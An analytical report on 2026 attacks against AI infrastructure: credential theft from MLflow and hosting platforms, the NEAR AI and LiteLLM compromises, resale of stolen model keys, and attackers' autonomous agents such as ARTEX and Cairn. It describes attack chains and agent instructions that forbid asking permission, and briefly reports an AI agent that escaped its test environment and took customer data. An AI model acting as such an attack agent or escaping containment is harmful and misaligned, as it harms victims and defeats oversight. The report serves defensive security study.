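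What an attacker can do with the credentials depends on the permissions the company gave the server. MLflow often needs access to the storage that holds a team's models and experiment data, so the attacker could probably reach at least those.

Criminals were stealing cloud credentials this way before they had AI platforms to attack. In 2019 an intruder used the same type of request to get cloud credentials from Capital One, a US bank, and took data on about 100 million people. MLflow's flaw let attackers do the same through another kind of server. Credential theft through MLflow is therefore poor evidence that the attackers were looking for machine-learning systems. They could have found exposed MLflow servers with any scanner that had a check for the flaw.

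### An intruder inside confidential hardware

NEAR AI offers "confidential" access to models, meant to keep customers' prompts private even from NEAR AI. In November 2026 an intruder broke into one of the servers that provide this service. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, attributes the break-in to a flaw in SGLang that let the intruder run code on the server and then move into other parts of the company's infrastructure.

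The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users of a discontinued chat service. The intruder also took data from 18 customers' AI agents, including chat histories, settings and logs, and logs exposed two customers' API keys. NEAR AI says that on 8 November the intruder could also have watched requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them. The company doesn't explain how it detected the intrusion. It replaced its credentials, took the chat service offline and fixed SGLang on all its servers.

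Normally, whoever controls a computer can read the memory of any program running on it. Confidential computing prevents this by running the program in a protected environment whose memory the hardware keeps encrypted. The hardware also signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code inside. A customer's software checks the certificate, then encrypts the prompt so that only that code, and not the machine's owner, can read it.

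But a model can't compute an answer from scrambled data, so the prompt has to be readable inside the protected environment. SGLang was running there, and the intruder's code ran with it and could read what it read. Encrypted memory protects against attacks from the host, but this intruder got in by sending the server a request. The certificate didn't help either, because it shows a customer which software the server loaded, and that software had a flaw.

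*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) gives a fuller account of that request. SGLang's function for updating a model's weights runs data it receives as code, much like the pickle flaws described earlier. Operators are supposed to protect the function with an administrator's password, but NEAR AI never set one. That left only NEAR AI's proxy between the function and the internet, and a bug in the proxy let an outside request through. Miller dates the attack to 6–8 November. NEAR AI's report mentions neither the missing password nor the proxy, so a reader would think SGLang was the whole problem.

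Outsiders had noticed part of the problem. NEAR AI publishes its configuration files so that anyone can check what it runs. In August teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, reported that SGLang's control functions needed no password. In September it added that only the proxy protected them. It didn't notice the flaw in the proxy or that one of the functions could run code. The intruder could have read the same public files. Publishing them still seems right, because customers couldn't otherwise check the privacy promise, but attackers can also see any weakness that reviewers report and nobody repairs.

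Of the cases here, this one looks most like adversarial discovery. The proxy was NEAR AI's own software, so a general scanner is unlikely to have had a check for its bug, and someone had to combine the bug with a particular function in SGLang. NEAR AI also reported the SGLang flaw to the engine's developers after the attack, which suggests they had no fix yet. The SGLang part of the attack was less original, because CERT/CC had been publishing similar flaws in the engine since March. Nobody has publicly identified the intruder, and it's hard to infer a motive from the stolen data, which was mostly account details and chats.

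### In through a dependency

In the attacks described so far, the servers accepted harmful requests from outside. A server behind a firewall can still install harmful software, because it gets programs like LiteLLM from PyPI, the public index of Python software, often as components of other packages. On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI.

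HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* traces the attack to 19 March, when TeamPCP replaced released versions of Trivy, a program that checks software for known flaws. LiteLLM's automated release system did not specify which version of Trivy to run, so it picked up the altered one. That copy stole the token LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, and five days later the group used it to publish its own versions of LiteLLM. They were available for about 45 minutes before PyPI blocked them.

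The first poisoned version ran its malware when a program loaded LiteLLM. The second ran it every time Python started on the machine, even if nothing used LiteLLM. Both collected cloud credentials, server login keys, cryptocurrency wallets and configuration files. In companies that used Kubernetes, the malware also tried to spread to every machine in the cluster, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. Callum McMahon of Futuresearch found the tampering after the package crashed inside the code editor Cursor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*. Without the crash, the package might have stayed up longer.

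*Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs a case in which a malicious package reached a container running an inference service on Microsoft's cloud. Credentials left the cluster 86 seconds later, and the attacker did not need a flaw with a CVE number.

In August the security company Hudson Rock linked an archive of the data stolen in March to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security. A domain's presence in the archive doesn't prove that anyone later broke into that company, and the data may have come from a single developer's laptop. The figure isn't comparable with PoeLLM's 3,400 victims, which are servers, although Lumen's researchers set the two side by side. 24 Канал's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць*, a Ukrainian news report, quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont as saying that some of the stolen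 keys still worked nearly five months later.

Kiran Raj of Endor Labs notes that TeamPCP's recent targets, LiteLLM and two security scanners, all run in places full of credentials. This explains the choice of LiteLLM better than the view of HackerNoon's author, who thinks TeamPCP chose it because an AI gateway has access to all of an organisation's model keys. The malware collected credentials of every kind, and the group could publish as LiteLLM only because LiteLLM happened to run a scanner the group had already poisoned.

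The attackers behind the second compromise, on 21 October, were more interested in models. About four and a half hours after the poisoned release, they were testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could use, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. The release had roughly 49,000 downloads in about 100 minutes. LiteLLM normally gets some 23 million a week, or about 230,000 every 100 minutes, so most installations probably requested an older version or used a stored copy.

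LiteLLM first said that the intruder in the October attack had taken engineers' tokens from the logs of the company's internal gateway. Two days after the release, it published a different explanation. On 27 May someone had put the master key to a test installation of its agent software in a public code repository. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the intruder used the key to get into that installation and took a token with full control of LiteLLM's code.

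## Breaches of AI hosting platforms and the use of stolen keys

LiteLLM lost control of its releases because nobody revoked a leaked key. That same October, intruders broke into several companies that each store keys for thousands of customers. Developers usually give a hosting platform the passwords and API keys their applications need, and the platform stores them as environment variables. A company that calls a model provider directly, rather than through its own gateway, keeps its provider key there too.

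### Nine platforms in a month

On 30 October 2026, *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, by Wiz researchers Read and McCarthy (2026), listed nine platforms that had disclosed security incidents that month. The researchers added others as reports came in, including Nvidia's Brev, and the list had 15 entries by mid-November, according to iTnews. These are the first nine.

| Platform | Date in Wiz's list | Way in, as the victim described it |
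|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 6 October | Stolen credentials |
| Andromeda | 9 October | Not given |
| Zeabur | 14 October | Stolen credentials |
| Lightning AI | 15 October | Stolen credentials |
| OpenCode | 16–17 October | An old internal system |
| Railway | 20 October | Unknown flaw in its build system |
| Warp | 23 October | An outside supplier |
| CommandCode | 28 October | Not given |
| Northflank | 30 October | Still under investigation in early November |

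Read and McCarthy found no single flaw or supplier that connected these incidents, and Infobae reports that Wiz lacked the evidence to attribute them all to one group. In every public account, however, the intruders targeted stored environment variables, especially those that give access to AI models.

The list is weaker evidence of how attackers choose their targets. Read and McCarthy don't explain what makes a company an AI developer platform, and several on the list, including Railway and Zeabur, host applications of all kinds. If a company was listed partly because AI keys were stolen, the list can't show that attackers prefer AI companies.

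Some of the October breaches at AI platforms may be part of a general increase across industries. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms for *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), and many of them said breaches had risen by 30% to 100%. However, LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026) reports from the same survey that Rapid7 saw 41% more incidents but no increase in critical ones, and that Sophos and Huntress had about as many cases as a year earlier.

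Incident counts can also mislead. In the same period, a researcher's AI agent that had escaped from its test environment took customer data from WorkOS, a company that provides login software to developers, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

### How the intruder got through Railway

Railway, which runs applications for developers, published the most detailed account of the wave. When a customer uploads code, a build server turns it into a runnable program. Several customers' builds share one virtual machine, and Railway relied on the software to confine each build to its own files.

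The attack began at 07:28 UTC on 20 October, when the attacker exploited a previously unreported flaw in that confinement. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* quotes Railway as saying the attacker could "partially escape filesystem isolation". This let the attacker read some of the host machine's files, including one that held a credential build servers use to identify themselves to other systems.

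Railway intended the credential for limited tasks such as uploading finished container images, and the attacker at first failed to use it anywhere else. But Temporal, the system that manages Railway's internal tasks, accepted anyone holding the credential as a trusted client. The attacker used Temporal to reach the stored histories of 353 builds and a copy of Railway's source code, iTnews reports.

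According to Inc. Russia, the attacker then searched the code for further weaknesses and found a mistake in the rules governing which identity a system may assume during deployment. The attacker used this mistake to obtain temporary cloud credentials, then used those to reach a machine holding a credential that could decrypt customers' variables.

Railway had encrypted the variables but, like a gateway, it had to be able to decrypt them for the programs that used them. Protecting them therefore depended on keeping outsiders away from the machines that could decrypt them, and three separate mistakes defeated that protection. The confinement was incomplete, the task system accepted a credential it didn't need to accept, and the deployment rules granted an identity to the wrong party. Fixing any one of these mistakes beforehand would probably have blocked this route, though the attacker was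 trying many others in parallel.

Railway's engineers worked in shifts against an attacker who used AI agents, and they shut the attacker out at 09:24 the next day, 26 hours after the attack began. By then the attacker could have decrypted the variables of at most 1.85% of Railway's workspaces, or about 100,000. The attacker also took tokens for linked accounts, such as GitHub, from 1,852 users. Railway found no evidence that anyone had downloaded customers' code repositories or opened their databases.

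The database logs are the best evidence of what the attacker wanted. They record queries that selected variables whose names matched AI providers and favoured customers with many stored variables. Inc. Russia reports that some attempts also targeted cloud platforms, databases and payment systems.

The thieves, or whoever got the keys from them, ran up about $740,000 of AI usage. That averages $7.40 across 100,000 workspaces, but many workspaces probably had no AI key, and a few customers must have taken most of the loss.

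Unlike the attackers in the dated decoy cases, Railway's attacker used a flaw that nobody had yet described. The attacker had studied the build system before 20 October, or bought the work of someone who had, and then learned Railway's internals from its source code and stole material specific to AI. Three of the four signs of adversarial discovery are therefore fairly clear. The fourth, that the attacker chose Railway because of AI, is not established, since the flaws could have existed at any company that builds other people's software.

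### Zeabur and Fireworks AI

Zeabur, a hosting company that lists seven employees, suffered two breaches in seven weeks. In the first, on 27 August, an attacker exploited a flaw in NextChat, a chat interface for AI models that a customer was running on servers shared with other customers. The attacker then got into the shared servers, and from there into Zeabur's own production systems. Zeabur blocked that route, changed internal passwords and published a report.

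In mid-October an attacker got back into Zeabur using administrators' credentials. Cybernews' *Zeabur to shut down after two consecutive breaches expose 3.2M records* (2026) quotes Zeabur's finding that these were "long-lived administrative credentials that were stored in plaintext". Some management interfaces were open to the internet. The attacker reached Zeabur's database, including the names and values of 3,218,965 environment variables. The breach affected 321,810 accounts, an average of about ten variables per account.

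Joseph Perry, a security researcher interviewed by Cybernews, says Zeabur apparently never replaced some of its administrators' credentials after the August breach, including tokens valid since January 2024. Zeabur thinks the October attacker may have used credentials from the first breach but has not confirmed it. If so, the attacker needed no new flaw. On 19 October, the company announced that it would close by the end of the year.

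Fireworks AI, which runs open models for tens of thousands of customers, also had two incidents. According to Infobae's summary of the company's bulletin, someone used internal credentials in October to read environment variables from evaluation jobs (tests of how well a model performs) in a limited number of accounts. Fireworks found no evidence that the intruder had reached models, training data or prompts.

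The second incident did expose prompts. UA.News' *Fireworks AI cyberattack exposed Notion customer chats* reports that the attacker got into Fireworks' account at its cloud provider and from there into its development system, and took payment information and some datasets. The stolen data included conversations from Notion, a workspace application whose AI features partly ran on Fireworks.

UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) shows how slowly a customer can learn what its supplier has lost. Fireworks reported the intrusion on the evening of 2 November, and at first the developers believed that it affected only synthetic test data. Notion cut the connection the next morning. Fireworks warned that real customer records were involved on 6 November, and the list was final on 8 November. The leak affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces.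 Most of the records had no author's name or workspace number, but the records contained everything that people had typed, which could include passwords.

One stolen key may have caused harm beyond the platform it came from. Cursor, which makes a code editor, announced on 13 November that a key leaked at Fireworks was connected with a tampered copy of an extension for the coding assistant Claude Code, according to InfoCity's *Кибератаки и сбои ноября затронули мировых IT-гигантов* (2026). Up to 5,000 Cursor users may have received the tampered copy from 29 October. Before Cursor's announcement, the link was based on preliminary remarks by a security chief at another company.

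Customers could do little to prevent any of this, and afterwards some only deleted their keys from the platform. Fireworks warned them that this doesn't cancel a key, because the platform holds only a copy. The key keeps working until its owner revokes it with the provider that issued it.

### Ordinary ways in

At five of the nine platforms in the table, the victim attributed the breach to stolen credentials, an old system or an outside supplier. Any hosting company could have had those problems ten years ago. Rackspace, an established cloud company, had such a breach on 17 November, when an intruder used stolen logins to get into its discount service, Rackspace Spot, and could read the secrets customers kept there. TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* (2026) reports that the company decided to close the service within days.

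ITPro's *Wiz: 80% of cloud breaches are caused by basic mistakes* (2026) reports Wiz's finding that known flaws, faulty settings, exposed secrets and similar lapses caused eight in ten cloud breaches in the previous year, 2025. The autumn wave fits that pattern well, with Railway as the main exception. What the attackers took shows their interest in AI much more clearly than how they got in.

This qualifies the claim that adversaries now hunt for AI flaws. The October intruders hunted for AI keys, as their database queries at Railway show, but they found most of them by obtaining a valid login. An AI company that patched every flaw in its inference engines and gateways within an hour would still have been vulnerable to them.

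Victims' accounts of the cause may also be incomplete. "Credential access" describes the step at which the intruder was recognisable, but not how the credential was stolen. Read and McCarthy note that Lightning AI had earlier suffered from a poisoned software package. Zeabur's August breach began with a flaw in an AI application. Some of the logins used in October may have been stolen through the kinds of attack described in earlier sections.

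### Two keys after the theft

Read and McCarthy traced two companies' stolen keys to one of the breached platforms, which they do not name. Both keys gave access to Amazon's Bedrock and had previously been used heavily from the platform's own servers.

Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested both keys with a single request from a home internet address, during a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations. The tester requested Claude Fable 5.1, an advanced Anthropic model, and when that failed, tried Opus 5.5, which worked.

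For the next few days, each key received only 14 to 120 calls a day from the same small program, and the calls on the two keys came about a minute apart. Read and McCarthy conclude that one automated job was checking whether the keys still worked. So few calls would barely have shown in the bill for an account that normally uses Bedrock heavily.

On the fourth day, someone tried the first key on one model after another from dozens of addresses. A few hours later, a script looked up the account's usage limits, and bulk traffic started from the same address 22 seconds after that. The users made about 800,000 calls in the 30 hours before the company dealt with the key, and about 90% succeeded. Amazon slowed or refused only about 6%, because the key's permissions let the users spread their calls over data centres around the world.

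Restrictions on the second key seem to have delayed its use but did not prevent it. After seven days, the key turned up in what looked like a reseller's pool of keys. Infobae reports that a single address then made about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, more than a million of them successful. The same version of one program had examined both keys beforehand.

Dividing the number of calls by the time shows how heavily each key was used. The comparison includes two cases reported by Google and CrowdStrike, a security company.

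| Case | Calls | Time | Calls per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz, first key | About 800,000 | 30 hours | 7.4 |
| Wiz, second key | About 1.7 million | 13 hours | 36 |
| Google, victim of a reseller | Over 500,000 | Under 8 hours | At least 17 |
| CrowdStrike, May 2026 | Nearly 200,000 | 2 minutes | About 1,700 |

One person could not type the 7.4 questions a second sent with the first key. If people each sent one question a minute, about 440 of them would have had to work through the night to match the first key's traffic, and about 2,200 to match the second's. Far fewer people could have produced this traffic with coding agents, which can call a model every few seconds as they work through a task. At one call every ten seconds, 74 agents would account for the first key and about 360 for the second.

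So the rates fit either a reseller with many customers or one buyer with a large automated job. Other details favour a reseller. Wiz saw the second key in an apparent pool, and the one address that used it could well have been a gateway that forwarded many customers' requests. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) reports a similar pattern in CrowdStrike's case, where many of the calls appeared to come from customers whom the attacker was routing through the victim's account.

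The quiet days may also be a sign that the keys were being sold. If one group steals keys and another uses them, the thief has to keep checking that the keys still work until it finds a buyer. One group may instead have done both and waited for the victims to relax. Either way, a company that revoked its key within three days of the breach would have lost almost nothing.

### What stolen access costs and who pays

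Attackers were already stealing and selling access to AI models before 2026, a practice Sysdig's researchers named LLMjacking in May 2024. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* describes the users its researchers had found since then. Some attackers wanted free access for themselves, while others sold it to people the providers had banned or to customers in sanctioned countries, who can't buy it legally.

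Google's threat researchers and its incident-response company Mandiant described a more organised business in November 2026. Some criminals break into companies, and others run what Google calls LLM Mixers, services that pool stolen keys and sell subscriptions to them. Jet Night, one of these services, charged about $60 a month for "unlimited" use, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026). A comparable legal subscription costs $100 to $250, so the discount was 40% to 76%, at least as large as the marketplace silver.inc's.

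One supplier of keys to Jet Night made the 500,000 calls in the table and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. Jet Night would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much. Google's researchers conclude that the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. They are probably right, although a reseller could cut its costs by sharing a few legal subscriptions among many customers. Either way, the comparison shows that victims can lose far more than the criminals earn.

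Jet Night's victim paid up to $2 per call. Wiz's two cases involved about 1.7 million successful calls worth more than $100,000 at list prices, an average of about six cents or somewhat more per call. Providers charge by the length of the text and the model used, so a $2 call probably carried a lot of text, as when a coding agent resends its whole history at each step. A six-cent call is closer to an ordinary question or a short task. The two sets of stolen keys may therefore have served quite different customers.

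A reseller pays nothing per call on a stolen key but loses access when the owner revokes it, so it has a strong incentive to use the key as fast as the provider allows. This is why the owner's bill jumps within hours, whereas illegal cryptocurrency mining adds to a bill slowly. Jet Night announced several outages to its subscribers, probably because victims had found the thefts and revoked their keys.

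Demand for stolen AI accounts seems to be growing. Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group told journalists in Warsaw that the group had seen only a handful of cases at the start of 2026. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy* (2026) reports that average prices for AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled during the year. Rising prices could also mean that stolen accounts had become scarcer. The figure comes from a September report, so it doesn't show how the October thefts affected the market.

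Mandiant's cases support the view that attackers often got in by ordinary means, since most began with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key or an active login session. But one intruder exploited CVE-2026-40217, a flaw in a LiteLLM gateway that visitors to Zenity's decoys had also tried to exploit in spring. This is one of the few links between what decoys recorded and an attack on a real company.

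Whether the owner of a stolen key must pay the bill depends on the provider. iTnews reports that after the Railway breach, Amazon and Google began to refund customers under their fraud policies, while OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company were reviewing claims one by one. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, kept to the no-refund rule in its terms. Anthropic was still in talks when Railway's report came out. Railway promised to cover whatever the providers would not. A company the size of Zeabur could hardly have done the same.

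Read and McCarthy collected unverified social media reports of about $371,000 in cryptocurrency stolen with keys stored on Railway, and of bills in the hundreds or thousands of dollars for users of OpenCode, a coding tool.

### The distillation theory

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. This saves much of the work of producing good answers from scratch, but the questions are expensive at list prices, so the developer has a motive to use stolen keys. Stolen keys would also hide the developer's identity from providers, which forbid distillation.

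Several victims suspect this is where their keys went. OpenCode blamed "a large scale distillation attack" that affected 1.4% of its Console service's users, according to its statement in Financiarul's *Clienții Railway trebuie să revoce și să înlocuiască cheile de acces* (2026). CommandCode gave the same explanation for its incident. Railway also thinks someone sold its customers' keys on for distillation, but it calls this a theory and has not established whether its attacker ran any of the resale services.

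The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) reports that early in 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of sending Claude large volumes of specially written prompts to train their own models, and that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek. Read and McCarthy name this practice, known as distillation, as one source of demand for stolen keys. These accounts give the suspicion some background, but no public evidence connects those companies with the October thefts.

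OpenCode made its claim the morning after the breach, when it could hardly have known what the eventual users would do with the keys. The traffic Wiz recorded is ambiguous. Three quarters of the successful calls on the first key went to Anthropic's Opus models, which both distillers and programmers would want. The calls were spread over several versions, with 36% for Opus 5, 22% for the newer Opus 5.5 and 10% for the older Opus 4.8. A single distiller would presumably have kept to the best version that worked, unless it was spreading its calls to stay within each model's limit. The mixture looks more like many customers with their own settings. TechRadar, summarising Railway's report, attributes the $740,000 to both coding agents and AI training pipelines.

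A victim could tell from the prompts whether its stolen keys were used for distillation or resale, but only if it had turned on prompt logging before the theft. Distillation needs questions on a planned range of subjects, often built from a template, while a reseller's customers would ask about their own code and affairs.

Amazon's decoy sensors captured records from attackers' AI agents between 3 October and 5 November, and the largest campaign among them was stealing credentials for AI models. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes Amazon calling it "a self-sustaining operation", in which the stolen keys were used to run the models that searched for more keys.

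## Attackers' use of AI agents to search for weaknesses

The agents in Amazon's records ran on ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version still circulate. Attackers also use similar tools, including Cairn, Strix, PentAGI and HexStrike AI. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), Microsoft has seen state groups and criminals using ARTEX.

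Attackers used AI agents before ARTEX appeared. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. With ARTEX, the operator needs to supply little more than a target and a goal.

### How an attack agent works

An attack agent chooses each check after reading the result of the last one, whereas a conventional scanner runs a fixed list of checks against a server. The attack framework ARTEX is a harness, software that connects an outside model to tools such as a scanner and a command line. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) summarises Microsoft's account of how it works. The operator names the targets, and a model breaks the job into objectives whose results the software can check. Planner agents choose tasks,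 worker agents carry them out with ordinary testing tools, and a reporter agent writes up what worked.

ARTEX stores what it learns in a database, according to Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*. One part of the database maps the target's servers and services, and another records every goal, weakness and attempt, including failed ones. The planner chooses what to do next after each new result.

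CrowdStrike found that ARTEX's planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens during a single intrusion, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, that would cost $140. Real prices vary, but The Vanguard USA reports that the FBI found attackers mostly run ARTEX on DeepSeek's cheaper models.

The agents also make mistakes. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* (2026) describes an intrusion investigated by Google in which errors suggested that several agents had overwritten one another's work. ARTEX rewrote its scripts and tried again. In other cases it failed because the stolen account lacked the necessary permissions or because security software blocked it.

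### Instructions that reached decoys

In summer 2026, the operators of another agent mistook Symantec's decoy for an open model server and sent it the agent's complete instructions. Help Net Security reports that these listed about 74 tools for scanning the internet, attacking common web software, copying databases and controlling a botnet. The operators let the agent take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. If each step took ten seconds, it could run for more than eleven days.

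That number is a limit the operators set, and nobody knows how far the agent got. The decoy ran none of the attackers' tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026). TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec does not say how many attackers or compromised victims there were. A day after the instructions arrived, the decoy received a request from a different address to decode a script that installs a cryptocurrency miner and seems to have been written for camera servers. If the same people sent the instructions and the request, they were using other people's AI models to look for fairly ordinary machines to mine on.

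Zenity Labs had captured a similar prompt on 20 March. Someone sent one of its Ollama decoys the full instructions for Strix, about 140,000 characters long, and pointed the agent at a third party's live website. The instructions call for at least 2,000 steps and forbid the agent to ask permission. This wording seems to come from Strix itself, so it is weak evidence about the operator. Running the agent on a stranger's server is more suspicious, since a tester with a client's permission would have no good reason to do that.

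Amazon's captures show more about what attackers wanted, because they include operators' orders. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, explains that ARTEX agents sent their working memory to decoys posing as model services. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the operators of the campaign to steal AI keys told the agents to work through countries in a set order, to prefer companies' production sites to personal projects, and to grade each stolen credential by what it could reach. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* (2026) lists the software they searched for, including LiteLLM, Langflow, RAGFlow, Open WebUI and Ollama.

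These operators clearly targeted AI platforms deliberately, but their methods were old. Their agents tried default administrator passwords, unfinished installations, exposed configuration files and known flaws, such as one in Langflow that its developers fixed in 2025. Amazon could not verify every outcome, and an agent's claim that it succeeded is weak evidence that it did. Decoys like these also catch only operators who run their agents on a stranger's model, so they miss anyone who pays for a model or runs one privately.

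### What the operators left open

ARTEX originally made its control page reachable from the internet by default, often with a default password, and many operators never changed these settings. *Agentic Attacks*, Wiz's study of these tools (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), cites a Censys count of more than 1,400 exposed consoles. Like the owners of the open Ollama servers, the attackers had left their systems exposed, so researchers could read their records.

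Exposed consoles are the best source on how often agents fail. The company NorForge found more than 20 open Cairn panels in October. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives figures from NorForge and from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team. The ARTEX figures in the table come from CrowdStrike and are for a China-linked group it calls VAPOR PANDA.

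| Observer | Tool | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorForge, largest group | Cairn | More than 1,100 attack projects | About one task in ten |
| Unit 42 | Cairn | 25 operations | 10 breaches |
| CrowdStrike | ARTEX | More than 200 organisations | 9 with confirmed activity after entry |

The rates aren't comparable, because one counts tasks, another operations and another organisations. The CrowdStrike figure is also uncertain. The Vanguard USA reported that the company had put the number of breached targets at about 140, so "breach" must have included much more than the nine cases in which intruders went on to work inside the network.

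A low success rate is enough for an attacker who can make many attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. NorForge found that the successful tasks took just under 23 hours on average, but an operator can run many at once and leave them unattended for most of that time.

Cisco Talos collected prompt logs that coding assistants had stored on attackers' own computers and found that many of the attackers were using AI for vulnerability research or to earn bug bounties. Like the exposed consoles, these logs come from attackers who were careless.

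### Telling an agent from a script

Victims usually see only the traffic. Railway's engineers described an attacker who tried many routes at once. In one incident, Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, counted about 400 requests to copy databases within an hour, though it did not confirm that any succeeded. At the security company Barracuda, an intruder started with an unused cloud key and reached about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours. Speed and volume alone can't prove that an agent was responsible, since an ordinary script can send 400 requests in an hour.

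A decoy is a better test because its owner controls what a visitor could know beforehand. Amazon built a fake MCP server with tools that had no public documentation. A visitor read the descriptions and within 348 milliseconds used the tool that handed out cloud credentials, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) adds that the longest pauses, 30 to 68 seconds, came when the visitor changed its approach. Amazon reasons that a person would have needed hours to understand the tools, and that a fixed script could not have called tools it had never seen.

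Amazon has only moderate confidence in this conclusion, and that level of confidence seems right. MCP servers describe their tools in a standard format, so a script could pick out any tool whose description mentions credentials, in less time than most large models take to begin an answer. The pauses and the five different methods the visitor tried for getting the data out are harder to explain without a model.

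### Agents that find flaws

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, the first such exploit that the group believed had been developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it in large-scale attacks on a popular open-source system administration tool. The flaw let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login step, because the developers had written a fixed exception into the code. Google told the tool's maker, which may have prevented the attacks.

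Google has "high confidence" that AI helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. Its evidence is the script's textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and invented severity score. These are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google adds that language models are good at noticing this kind of contradiction in a program's logic, which makes its explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

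The evidence from Amazon's Cairn case is stronger because Amazon had the agents' logs. Amazon found an open Cairn server whose operator had given the agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and told them to get control of a machine. The agents started on 8 September. They spent about 16 hours trying to take over a database that accepted connections without a password, and failed. The attempt took 148 actions, or one every six and a half minutes. That is slow for a machine, so each action was probably a series of commands. The agents also collected about 80 real usernames from university web pages and tried more than 30,000 combinations of names and passwords elsewhere, again without success.

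The agents got in through MONAI Label, an open-source server that helps researchers label medical images with AI. The developers had assumed that an uploaded file's name would not include a path to another folder, so a caller could use one to write files anywhere the program had access. The agents found this flaw about 11 minutes after they began mapping the program's functions. The title of IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* is misleading, because the agents took full control of the machine only in a later session.

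Amazon is highly confident that the flaw was previously unknown because it found no earlier advisory, fix or mention of it. The developers published an advisory on 18 November and a corrected version, 0.8.6, on 22 November, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026). In the four days between, operators could only follow the developers' advice to turn on logins and keep the server off untrusted networks.

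Other agents work from flaws that developers have already fixed. Google found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server. It compares a web application's code before and after a patch, identifies the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that it seemed to be aimed at French media, entertainment and education websites, not AI platforms. The method would work equally well on LiteLLM or Langflow, whose patches are public. But the operator described the agent as a "pilot" in notes, and the stolen data on the same server doesn't show how many break-ins it managed by itself.

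AI also produces many exploits that don't work. PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, received patches for two flaws on 21 October. Hundreds of useless exploits then appeared online, and defenders had to check each one.

### A threshold, or more of the same

Google's public position changed quickly. In April, its researchers said that mass attacks run by agents had not yet been widely seen, according to Mitchell's *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (2026). On 8 September, the day the Cairn agents started on the universities, Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quoted Google as saying it had seen no "fully autonomous pipelines" in use. Google's report of 16 November is titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three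 Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months.

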